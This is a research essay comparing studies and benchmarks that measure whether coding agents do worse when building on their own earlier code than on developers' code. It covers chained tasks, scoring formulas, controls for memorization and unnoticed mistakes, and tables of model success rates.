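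At the first step, 15.0% of the failures were solvable in the single-step runs, although both kinds of run start from the same code. The share rises to 55.6% at step 3 and to more than 80% beyond step 12. This rise can't simply be read as growing damage from bad code, because most of the later "failures" are steps that the agents never attempted. The 57.0% is 12,111 out of 21,234 failed steps, but the logs contain only 3,342 failed runs, each of which ended at its first failure. Roughly five in six of the failed steps are therefore automatic zeros. An unattempted step counts as solvable from the reference if the agent passed it in the single-step test, and agents passed 51% of all steps in that test on average. The total of 21,234 is also larger than the 11,804 steps that 13 agents could attempt in four tries, because the logs include resumed and partial runs.

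Jin and colleagues make a similar count. Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs in their own repositories, and in 318 of these cases (48%) the same agent fixed the bug when it started from the reference. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the agents' accumulated errors, but some would arise by chance here too.

The remedy is to report both kinds of discordant pair. If $n$ is the number of paired runs, then

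$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{n_{\text{own only}} - n_{\text{reference only}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{own only}}$ counts the steps that succeed only from the agent's own code, and $n_{\text{reference only}}$ those that succeed only from the reference. In the table above, this is (75 − 75)/400, or zero. If the counts were 40 and 110 instead, the carry-over effect would be −17.5 points.

### SWE-Milestone's larger gap

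Deng and colleagues built 98 tasks, called milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each milestone is a group of related commits with a single goal, and becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. In the continuous setting, the agent develops one repository from start to finish. In the independent setting, it begins each milestone from the project's own code at that point.

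Strong models score over 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting is 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop is largest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. No model completes more than 13.37% of the milestones in the continuous setting without a failed test.

The 80% independent score is partly a result of how the tasks were written, since the annotators worked towards a high score. They had a strong agent try each milestone starting from the reference code, looked at the tests it failed, and added missing information to the specification. After several rounds of this, leading models typically reached 80% to 90%, according to the paper. This is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks, and the annotators also checked the specifications in continuous runs.

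The scoring also makes a big difference. A milestone's score combines recall, the share of its fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes, with a precision that falls as old tests break:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{broken}} + 1} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

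An average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. If an agent does the new work perfectly but has left 100 old tests broken since an earlier milestone, precision is 18/118, or 0.15, and the score is 0.26, even though under 2% of the old tests are broken. The same 100 tests can lower the score of every later milestone until the agent fixes them.

This helps to explain the curves that Deng and colleagues fit to each model's cumulative score. They use

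$$y = a(1 - e^{-bx})$$

where $x$ is progress through the project, $a$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, and $b$ controls how soon the curve flattens. In the independent setting, the cumulative score grows almost in a straight line. In the continuous setting, it levels off for every model. When the authors separate the two components, recall continues to grow nearly linearly while precision levels off. They infer that agents remain able to build new features but cannot stop regressions from piling up.

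Poor design could produce this pattern by making each change more likely to break something, but so could a few ordinary mistakes that nobody repairs. A later milestone may also need a feature that the agent never finished, or the code may not compile, in which case the tests cannot run. The gap between 80% and 38% is not a measure of technical debt, because it includes all of these, along with any effect of working in one long conversation that the software repeatedly shortens. Deng and colleagues also follow individual broken tests from one milestone to the next, which helps with tracing causes.

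### Separating the repository from the conversation

Shastry and colleagues built the SWE-STEPS dataset from chains of pull requests (proposed code changes) in six Python projects. In one setting, they reset the repository to the developers' code after every pull request. In another, the agent kept its repository and its memory of the whole chain. On the smallest version of the dataset, with 80 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.25% with resets and 43.75% without. GPT-5.2 fell only 7.5 points, from 56.25% to 48.75%. On a larger version with 276 pull requests, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56.52% to 36.59%.

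The code can't be the only cause of these differences. Without resets, the agent also has to keep passing the tests of all the earlier pull requests, and its memory causes serious problems. Shastry and colleagues had a model classify Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures. In the largest group, with 20 cases, the agent went back to an earlier request. In one case, it was supposed to fix an error in how the data library pandas reads nested data, but it saw old test output about a different feature and rewrote that feature instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 18 fewer pull requests without resets than with them, so this kind of confusion could account for the whole drop.

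ChainSWE handles this better by running three settings. In the first, the agent starts each bug from the developers' fixes for all the earlier ones. In the second, it starts from its own repository but with a new conversation, and in the third it also keeps the old conversation. The limits are the same throughout, at 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug. The benchmark has 304 bugs in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long, and Jin and colleagues tested seven models with three ways of managing long conversations. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7:

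| Bug's position in the chain | Developers' fixes | Own repository, new conversation | Own repository, old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Second | 68.0% | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| Third | 72.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |

The settings agree on the first bug, as they should, but after that agents do much worse when they start from their own repositories. Across all models and positions, the success rate is 58.9% when agents start from the developers' fixes, 36.5% when they start from their own repositories, and 36.9% when they also keep the old conversation. All 21 combinations of model and conversation method do worse from the agents' own repositories. This is good evidence of a large carry-over effect. Keeping the conversation makes little difference on average, though GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from it.

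The exact size is less certain. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from the developers' code, and this selection favours the developers' code as a starting point. The developers' version also includes their tests for the earlier bugs, which an agent can run to check whether it has broken anything. In the other settings, only the agent's own patches carry over.

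ChainSWE's results also suggest that most of the carry-over effect comes from earlier fixes that failed, and much less from fixes that worked but left the code harder to change. Models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when working from the developers' code and in 17.0% when working from their own repositories, a much smaller difference than the one for single bugs. In a fully solved chain, each bug after the first starts from the agent's own passing code, so this comparison is close to a swap of certified code. Jin and colleagues call it less diagnostic because one missed bug fails the whole chain, but that seems to be an advantage for this question. In their own repositories, the models fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains, and roughly three quarters of those successes came in chains with no earlier failure.

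## Swapping earlier code that passes its tests

To measure the authorship effect, an experimenter needs two versions of the earlier code that both pass their tests. Two studies from 2026 tried to make such pairs. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, published in June, agents' success rate on later tasks was about 5 percentage points lower when they built on agent code. Later that year, Cuadron and Gupta reported an average loss of 1 point. For a team that already tests everything its agent submits, a 5-point loss might justify also reviewing the design of working code, but a 1-point loss probably wouldn't.

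### Emptying functions and having the agent refill them

The June study's method, CodeThread, makes an earlier step out of code that already exists. It starts from a standard benchmark task, which consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request), the project's code at the time, the developers' fix and the tests. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Delete the bodies of the functions involved in the issue, but keep their names and parameters.
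2. Have a language model read the original functions and write instructions for restoring them.
3. Have the agent fill in the empty functions from those instructions.
4. Keep the result only if it passes every pass-to-pass test and still fails every fail-to-pass test.
5. Give the agent the original issue twice, once on its own restored functions and once on the developers' originals, and grade both results with the benchmark's tests.

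If the rewritten code passes the pass-to-pass tests, the old behaviour is back. If it also fails the fail-to-pass tests, the agent has not already resolved the issue, so there is still something to measure in the later step. In the expense program, the experimenter would empty the tidy version's load and save functions, have the agent rewrite them, and then ask for JSON support in both versions.

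The instructions leave the agent little freedom. One function in the astronomy library astropy combines two models by stacking their matrices side by side. Its instructions name the helper function that counts the outputs, explain how to build a matrix for each model, and give the library call that joins them. The agent also refills only 3.5 functions in 1.8 files on average. CodeThread therefore tests how an agent writes the inside of a function, and gives little evidence of how it would lay out a program. An agent could hardly scatter its format code over four commands under these conditions, so the method probably misses some of the debt that agents create when they design freely.

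### CodeThread's results

The researchers ran four models on tasks from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual contain bug fixes, FeatBench contains new features, and SWE-Bench Pro contains longer changes that often span several files. Each model ran once per task from each starting state, with a limit of 250 steps and $3. The filter kept different tasks for different models, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks kept for all four. The table gives the success rates in per cent, first for runs that started from the developers' code and then for runs that started from the agent's own. The last row adds up the published rates.

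| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |
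| All | 406 | 53.2 → 47.0 | 46.1 → 46.1 | 52.2 → 42.6 | 53.4 → 47.3 |

The largest drop is 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. In four of the sixteen combinations, the agent did as well or better on its own code, but the gains were small. Claude gained one task out of 16 on FeatBench, and GPT-5's gains were one task out of 32 and two out of 259. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is equally weak evidence, since it amounts to two tasks. Overall, GPT-5 solved 187 tasks from each starting state, so the study found no net authorship effect for it.

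The drop in success also varied with the kind of task. Averaged over the four models, it was 8.2 points on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), 6.3 points on new features and 4.1 points on bug fixes. GPT-5 was again an exception, gaining 2.9 points on refactoring.

With one run per starting state, luck alone produces many discordant pairs. CodeThread had 454 among the roughly 2,560 pairs from all the tasks that each model completed. In 292 of them (64.3%), the agent succeeded only from the developers' code, and in the other 162 only from its own. Chance alone would give an even split of about 227 each, give or take 21. The true margin is wider because several models attempted the same tasks, so the pairs are not fully independent, but an excess of 65 over an even split is still hard to attribute to chance. Overall, the agent had 130 fewer successes from its own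 code, a drop of about 5 percentage points.

SWE-Bench Pro supplies nearly two thirds of the shared tasks and shows the largest drop, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Most broken tasks should shrink the measured effect, because an unsolvable task fails from both starting states. The effect would grow only if a faulty test required some detail that the developers' version had and the agent's did not.

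### What CodeThread's filter lets through

The filter appears to retain about half of the tasks, although *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* says it retains a large majority. By the study's own counts, 704 of the 1,377 candidate tasks remain for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5, and only 29% remain for all four models.

Requiring the old tests to pass removes the agent's worst code, but requiring the new tests to fail also removes some of its best. In a bug-fix task, the developers' original function contains the bug, so if the agent writes the function correctly from the start, that case is excluded from the comparison. Keeping such cases would instead give the agent credit for writing code that is easy to extend when there was nothing left to do.

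The study treats the two versions as functionally equivalent because they pass the same tests, but those tests cover only part of what a function does. In one web interface, the agent's restored code gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the developers' code lacked, and no existing test caught the difference. In the later step, the agent copied the property to a new option, so the dialog box never opened and all nine tests of the new work failed. This looks more like an unnoticed mistake than working code that is hard to change. Such differences are probably not rare, since changes to input checks and error handling were among the few features that predicted when only the developers' version would succeed. Some of the 5 points may therefore come from the kind of harm that certification is supposed to remove.

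### Building the earlier code request by request

Cuadron and Gupta use a stricter method, which they call Matched Foundations. The agent writes the earlier code by working through one of their chains of 20 requests. Hidden tests grade every request, and if the agent fails, it retries until it passes or reaches a cap. After 4, 9 and 14 requests, the agent attempts the next request eight times from its own passing code and eight times from the developers' code for the same requests, with the same specification, budget and grader. Cuadron and Gupta average the results within each repository and then across repositories, so that a repository with many comparisons doesn't dominate.

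The agent has much more freedom than in CodeThread, because the specifications name only the functions and classes that the tests call and leave the rest of the design to the agent. The swap also replaces more code. Over 20 requests, the developers' changes add a median of 0.9 times as much code as the project had at the beginning. If agents' design choices do lasting harm, this method is more likely to detect it.

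Eleven models went through the comparison. The last column leaves out cases where the next request's tests already passed before anyone had worked on it:

| Model | From developers' code | From own code | Difference in points | Without already-solved requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | −3.3 | −3.4 |
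| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 92.8% | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 94.0% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 94.1% | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 95.0% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The differences range from −3.6 to +0.8 points and average −1.0. The 95% intervals exclude zero for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. One such result among eleven models could easily arise by chance, but three are more than one would expect. The small gains in the GPT models mostly disappear when already-solved requests are excluded. An agent sometimes does more than requested, which gives it a head start on the next request regardless of how easy its code is to change.

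These averages include rare cases with large losses. In 72% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model, all eight attempts succeeded from both starting states. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 84%, so its whole 3.6-point loss comes from the other 16% of comparisons, where the average loss must be around 20 points. In 10 of its 294 comparisons, it succeeded at least four fewer times out of eight on its own code. For Claude Fable 5, the share of requests solved at least once in eight attempts was 3.6 points lower on its own code, with an interval from −7.1 to −0.5, so it could solve some requests only from the developers' version.

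If debt builds up, the loss should grow as the agent writes more of the program. These are the differences by depth, in percentage points, for six of the models:

| Model | After 4 requests | After 9 requests | After 14 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | −1.4 | +1.4 | −3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.7 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.7 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 | +3.8 | +1.7 |
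| GLM-5.2 | −2.4 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.3 | +1.0 | +2.8 |

There is no steady growth. However, the intervals are widest after 14 requests (for Claude Fable 5, from −7.9 to +1.1), and the comparisons at that point include only projects in which the agent got all 14 requests right. A moderate build-up of debt could therefore go undetected.

### When the agent can see the earlier tests

A repository may be easier to work in if it includes the tests for earlier requests, whoever wrote the code. To check whether this affects the comparison, Cuadron and Gupta ran it twice for each of four models, once with the developers' tests for all the earlier requests in both starting states and once with them in neither. The main results use the version without these tests. The tests for the next request stayed hidden in both versions.

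For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, visible tests raised success rates by 4 to 5 points from either starting state. An agent can use the tests to see when it has broken something and to learn names and conventions that later tests rely on. The difference between the two starting states changed little, by −0.4 to +1.5 points across the four models, and every interval included zero. Because of technical problems, the overall success rates of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can't be compared between the two versions, but the problems affected both starting states alike, so the differences between starting states are still usable.

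An experimenter can therefore show the tests or hide them, as long as both sides get the same treatment. Showing them to only one side would add several points to the measured effect. ChainSWE has this imbalance. Four or five points would be a modest part of its drop of about 22, but seeing the tests could help more there because its agents have more room to improve.

### Why the two studies disagree

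The number of runs does not explain the disagreement. A single run gives a less precise estimate than eight, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. Repeating CodeThread's runs would reduce the scatter among its benchmarks without changing its average much.

High success rates explain more. Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's comparison succeed about 94% of the time from the developers' code, so most requests are too easy to reveal any harm. In CodeThread's shared tasks the figure is 51%. Averaging over the models in each study gives:

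| | Failure rate from developers' code | Failure rate from own code | Difference in points | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeThread | 48.8% | 54.2% | 5.5 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 5.8% | 6.8% | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

The difference in points is five times as large in CodeThread, but the studies nearly agree when the difference is measured relative to the starting failure rate. The ratios in the second row are uncertain because they are based on few failures. Even so, "5 points against 1" doesn't show that agents' code has become five times easier to build on. A comparison limited to requests that a model sometimes fails when it starts from the developers' code would be fairer.

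A third study suggests that easy tasks don't fully explain why no loss appears. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* also found no loss on certified code, even though its agents succeeded on only about 54% of those later tasks and so had plenty of room to do worse.

That study and Cuadron and Gupta's also both use small programs. Half of Cuadron and Gupta's repositories have 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain begins, which an agent can read in full before it edits anything. The median repository in the third study has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median change in its developers' patches is 17 lines in a single file. CodeThread instead uses established projects such as astropy. Poor structure should hurt an agent more when it can't see the whole program at once, and CodeThread's results are consistent with that. The average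 loss was 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer changes, and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. But those benchmarks differ in other ways, and a proper test would split each study's results by project size.

The two studies also have no models in common. Newer models may write better code or handle bad code better. In Cuadron and Gupta's results, Claude Opus 5.5 lost less than Claude Opus 5 and 4.8, and GLM-5.3 lost less than GLM-5.2. But GPT-5, the oldest of CodeThread's four models, was the only one of them with no net loss. Running current models on CodeThread's tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

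The studies also differ in how strictly they enforced equivalence. Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests target the behaviour that each earlier request introduced, and the agent had to pass them before continuing. CodeThread relied on the project's existing tests for the emptied functions, which could miss errors like the disabled menu option. Writing extra tests for the restored functions and removing the versions that fail them would show how many of the 5 points remain. I suspect this matters a good deal, but the published results can't confirm it.

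An exploratory analysis in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* counts against another possible explanation, that CodeThread finds more harm because its later task concerns the very functions that the agent rewrote. When the agent's earlier changes overlapped with the functions that the next task had to modify, cases where the agent succeeded only from its own code became more common, and the agent used fewer tokens. The explanation was plausible because a flaw does no damage if the next request never touches the flawed code. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, 73% of requests use a function, class or module from an earlier request, but only 29% use one from the request just before.

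### Tests and memories that favour the developers' version

Any swap against the developers' code has to deal with later tests that fit that code too closely. The 14 chains that Cuadron and Gupta dropped for this reason came from six repositories. But real debt can also make a model fail a test on its own code and pass it on the developers' code, so dropping chains on that evidence may have removed some cases of harm. Six repositories out of about 146 could shift the average by at most 4 points, which is still large compared with an average of 1 point. It is safer to have someone who can't see the results judge whether the specification supports each test.

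A model's memory of the developers' code could bias the comparison in either direction. If the model remembers the developers' next change, it can apply that change to their code, where it fits, but not to its own, which would exaggerate the harm from agent code. A model that remembers their earlier code may reproduce it when asked to write its own version, which would hide the harm. The second bias could affect CodeThread, because its emptied functions come from public projects and an agent might retype them from memory.

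Dates can't rule out memorization in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, because only one of the 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff among the models they checked. Their recall test is more informative. It gives a model the beginning of a block of changed code and counts how often the model's continuation is at least 90% similar to the original. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate at 19.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5 (15.1%), Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (4.9%). No other model exceeded 1.7%. The Claude models recalled other old code from the same repositories at similar rates, so they seem to know the projects in general.

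The models rarely seem to use this knowledge when they work. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly in the recall test, but its own solutions to those requests contained only 20% of the lines in those blocks on average. Across the ten models in the main benchmark, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the submitted changes were near copies of the developers'.

It is harder to say whether memory helps the models succeed. Claude Opus 5.5's chain completion rate was 4.6 points lower in the repositories it had memorized than in the others (interval −17.6 to +7.9). The difference was +8.9 points for Claude Opus 5 (−4.6 to +21.9), +10.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 (−7.3 to +28.4), and −7.2 for Claude Fable 5 (−24.4 to +10.5). These intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial advantage, and they apply to the completion of whole chains, not to the difference between the two starting states.

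The authorship results are mixed evidence that memory favours the developers' version. The four Claude models, which have the best recall, lost 2.5 points on average when they built on their own code, while the other seven models lost 0.2, which fits this explanation. But Claude Opus 5.5, which has the best recall of all, lost only 0.6 points, and GLM-5.2 lost 2.6 despite reproducing none of its 97 blocks. Splitting each model's difference by whether it had memorized the repository would test the explanation more directly.

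### The code that never gets certified

Certification can exclude the worst debt from the measurement. Suppose the agent's first version of the expense program is so tangled that the agent never gets JSON support to work, even after many retries. The comparison at the currency request then has no certified agent code to use, so the program is dropped. The remaining programs are the ones where the agent's design caused less trouble.

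Many comparisons are lost this way. Cuadron and Gupta list 40 to 64 of the 140 repositories as never certified, depending on the model. But 118 to 131 repositories contribute at least one comparison, so "never certified" apparently means that the agent got stuck before the deepest comparison. If each repository supplies one chain with three depths, there were 420 possible comparisons per model, of which the models reached 283 to 332, so up to a third are missing. If the true loss were zero in the two thirds that remain and 15 points in the missing third, the overall loss would be 5 points, the same as in CodeThread.

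An agent might get stuck because of bad code, but also because a request is hard. When two strong models started from the developers' code, with up to 16 attempts between them, one in five of the benchmark's specifications were solved by neither model. A retry cap also affects agents differently, because a weaker agent may need more attempts to produce code of the same quality.

When an agent gets stuck, the experimenter can test whether its earlier code or the request's difficulty was the cause, without discarding the case. If the agent gets stuck on request 7, its code for the first six requests is still certified, so request 7 is a valid later step. The experimenter can complete the pair by running request 7 from the developers' code with the same number of retries. If the agent succeeds there, its own earlier code probably stopped it, and the case counts toward the authorship effect.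 If it fails there as well, the request was too hard for it from either starting point. Stopping points chosen this way are not a random sample, because each one begins with a failure on the agent's own code, and a lucky run from the developers' code would look like evidence of debt in the agent's. The experimenter should therefore make fresh attempts from both states and count only those.

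## Separating debt from unnoticed mistakes, hard tasks and the agent's limits

When ten models worked through Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests, only 51% of attempts on average ended with a repository that passed every hidden test. Bad design probably can't explain most of those failures, because certified agent code is almost as good a base for later requests as the developers' code. The failures may come from unnoticed mistakes, hard requests, the agent's limits or the length of the chains, since each of the 20 requests is another chance to fail.

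A tester can check these explanations by adding controls one at a time, roughly in this order:

| Control | Explanation it checks |
|---|---|
| Predict the success of the whole chain from single steps | More steps give more chances to fail |
| Count only the later step's own tests | One old failure counts again at every step |
| Run the same later step from the reference | The later step is hard |
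| Start a new conversation on the same code | The old conversation misleads the agent |
| Report the mistake and allow a repair | The mistake itself does the harm |
| Repeat the attempt and raise the limits | The agent had bad luck or too little time |
| Give the same code to other agents | The step is beyond this agent |

### Twenty chances to fail

An agent that passes each of four independent steps 80% of the time will pass all four only 41% of the time, even if its early work does nothing to make the later steps harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend working out such a prediction before running the whole task. The tester divides the task into steps, runs the agent on each step from a correct starting state, and multiplies the success rates:

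$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the agent's chance of passing step $i$ when the earlier steps are already done correctly. The tester then lets the agent do the whole task without interruption and calculates the residual:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

A residual of zero means that the whole run went as well as the single steps predicted, and a positive one means that it went worse. If success requires passing every step in turn, the residual is also a sum over the steps:

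$$\Gamma_H = \sum_i \ln \frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the chance of passing step $i$ in the uninterrupted run, given that the agent has passed all the earlier steps.

Suppose an agent passes the three requests of the expense program 95%, 90% and 80% of the time when it starts each one from the tidy code. The predicted rate of passing all three is then 68%. If the agent passes all three in only 45% of uninterrupted runs, the residual is ln(0.684/0.45), or 0.42. If the pass rates within those runs are 95%, 85% and 56%, the three terms are 0, 0.06 and 0.36. Most of the shortfall therefore appears at the currency request, though the scattered format code from the first request may still have caused it.

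The tester next changes one thing, such as the conversation or the repository, and checks whether the residual shrinks, because the residual alone doesn't identify a cause. Peng and colleagues want testers to fix the steps, starting states and budgets in advance. They would draw a conclusion only if the residual keeps the same sign under several reasonable ways of dividing the task.

Each $r_i$ covers only runs that have passed everything so far, so a mistake that the tests catch can't affect any later term. The residual therefore measures little of the effect of building on broken code. It mostly measures the difficulty of building on working code, along with any effect of a long conversation.

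Small errors in $q_i$ also change the prediction a lot over twenty steps. In Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of certified code, Claude Fable 5 passed 95.1% of requests from the developers' code. In a separate test with one request per project, it passed 97.2%, or 99.7% excluding 28 ungraded attempts. Raising these rates to the twentieth power predicts that 37%, 57% or 95% of chains will finish without a failure. The actual figure was 38%, so the residual could be −0.04, 0.40 or 0.91, depending on the rate used. Using one average rate for every chain adds another error, because chains of easy requests do better than the average suggests. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply pass rates within each task before averaging over tasks.

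In the table of chain results below, the second column counts attempts whose final repository passed every test, and the third counts those that also had no failures along the way. The last column, based on a single attempt per chain, gives the change in completion when the agent is told that a request has failed and gets one chance to repair it.

| Model | Chains completed | No failure on the way | Completed at least once in eight attempts | Change with failure messages |
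|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% | +7.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% | +8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% | +2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 72.1% | +12.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 76.1% | +22.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% | +16.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 60.7% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% | +1.1 |
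| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% | +6.4 |

A small risk of failure repeated at each request explains the third column well. In chains with no failure so far, each new request brought the first failure about 3–6% of the time, depending on the model. If Claude Opus 5.5's rate stayed constant, 56.8% of its chains would finish without a failure on the first attempt, and 55.7% did. The same calculation comes within three percentage points of the actual result for every model.

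For all ten models, though, the rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five, and for GPT-6 Astra it doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%. This is a little surprising, because the chains that stay unbroken that long should be the easier ones. Accumulating debt could explain the rise, but so could the growing number of old tests that a change might break.

### The request after a mistake

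To measure the effect of a single mistake, Cuadron and Gupta went back to the models' unnoticed mistakes, restored the repository and the conversation, and issued the next request without mentioning the mistake. They counted a failure only if the next request's own tests failed, so a test that was already failing could not count twice. The old mistake can still cause such a failure if the new feature depends on the broken one.

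For the ordinary control, they used the next request after a certified pass, weighted so that both groups came from the same positions in the chain. They also tried several other treatments on five models. The table shows how often the next request failed, in per cent:

| Starting point | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a certified pass | 3.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
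| After an unnoticed mistake | 21.8 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| Same requests, developers' code | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 | – | – |
| After a mistake, a failure message and one repair attempt | 15.1 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 22.7 |
| Of these, where the repair worked | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Of these, where the repair did not work | 22.7 | 28.2 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 31.1 |

In the first two rows, the failure rate is 13 to 24 points higher for requests that follow one mistake, but the mistake may not account for all of that difference. The two rows cover different requests, and those that follow a mistake tend to be harder. Weighting by position doesn't correct for this.

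### Running the same requests from the developers' code

The third row of results avoids that problem. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta had the same model attempt each request that followed a mistake twice, starting from the developers' code. They first checked that this code passed the previous request's tests and failed the next one's, to make sure there was still work to do.

The total rise in failures then splits into two parts. The difference between the ordinary control and the developers' code reflects harder requests or other selection. The difference between the developers' code and the agent's broken code reflects the starting state. In percentage points:

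| Model | Total rise | Harder requests or selection | Starting state (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.2 | 9.2 | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 15.4 | −4.0 | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

For Claude Fable 5, about half of the apparent harm comes from the requests. The interval for the other half includes zero, so this model's results alone can't show that the broken state did any harm. With only the ordinary control, the estimated harm would have been 18 points, with an interval of 8 to 29, and the broken state would have appeared to be the cause.

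Kimi K3, by contrast, failed these requests less often from the developers' code (5.6%) than ordinary requests after a certified pass (9.6%), so there is no sign that the requests were harder, and the whole gap comes from the starting state. However, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 ran with a different reasoning setting and through a different service when they started from the developers' code. If the change helped Kimi K3, its 19-point estimate is too high. Cuadron and Gupta mention no such change for GPT-6 Astra, so its 15-point estimate is the most trustworthy of the three.

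The developers' code differs from the agent's in authorship as well as correctness. Authorship probably matters little here, since all three models did about as well on their own certified code as on the developers' code. If so, most of the harm from the starting state must come from the mistake.

When the next request did not touch the code of the failed one, the starting state still made a difference of 25.8 points for Claude Fable 5, 21.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 14.0 for Kimi K3. This is hard to explain, because the starting state should have mattered less for these requests. The intervals are very wide (5.7 to 51.5 for Claude Fable 5), so the first two figures may just be noisy. But a repository with one known mistake may also have other flaws that the tests missed, and those could affect unrelated requests.

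### Replacing the conversation

After a mistake, the conversation contains the agent's false belief that the work is finished. To test whether this affects later work, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same broken repository in a new conversation. The failure rate on the next request rose 4.1 points for Claude Fable 5 (interval 0.7 to 8.2), rose 0.4 for Kimi K3 and fell 1.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A new conversation therefore did not help, and the old one can't have caused the failures.

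This result also affects the split for Claude Fable 5. Its attempts from the developers' code were made in new conversations, but its attempts after a mistake continued the old one. Comparing only attempts made in new conversations would raise the estimate for the starting state from about 9 points to about 13.

A new conversation can hurt because the agent forgets earlier requirements. In the command-line library cleo, one request was to add three decorators, which are markers above a function that register it as a command, and each had to work alone. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a new conversation, saw in the project history that the decorators were new and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that two no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from the previous request failed.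 Every request in the main benchmark opens a new conversation, and in 38.5% of first failures there, the agent likewise passed all the new request's tests but broke something older.

### Reporting the mistake

If the mistake causes the harm, repairing it should remove the harm. Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that external verification had failed and that it should fix the repository, without saying what was wrong. The models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one attempt.

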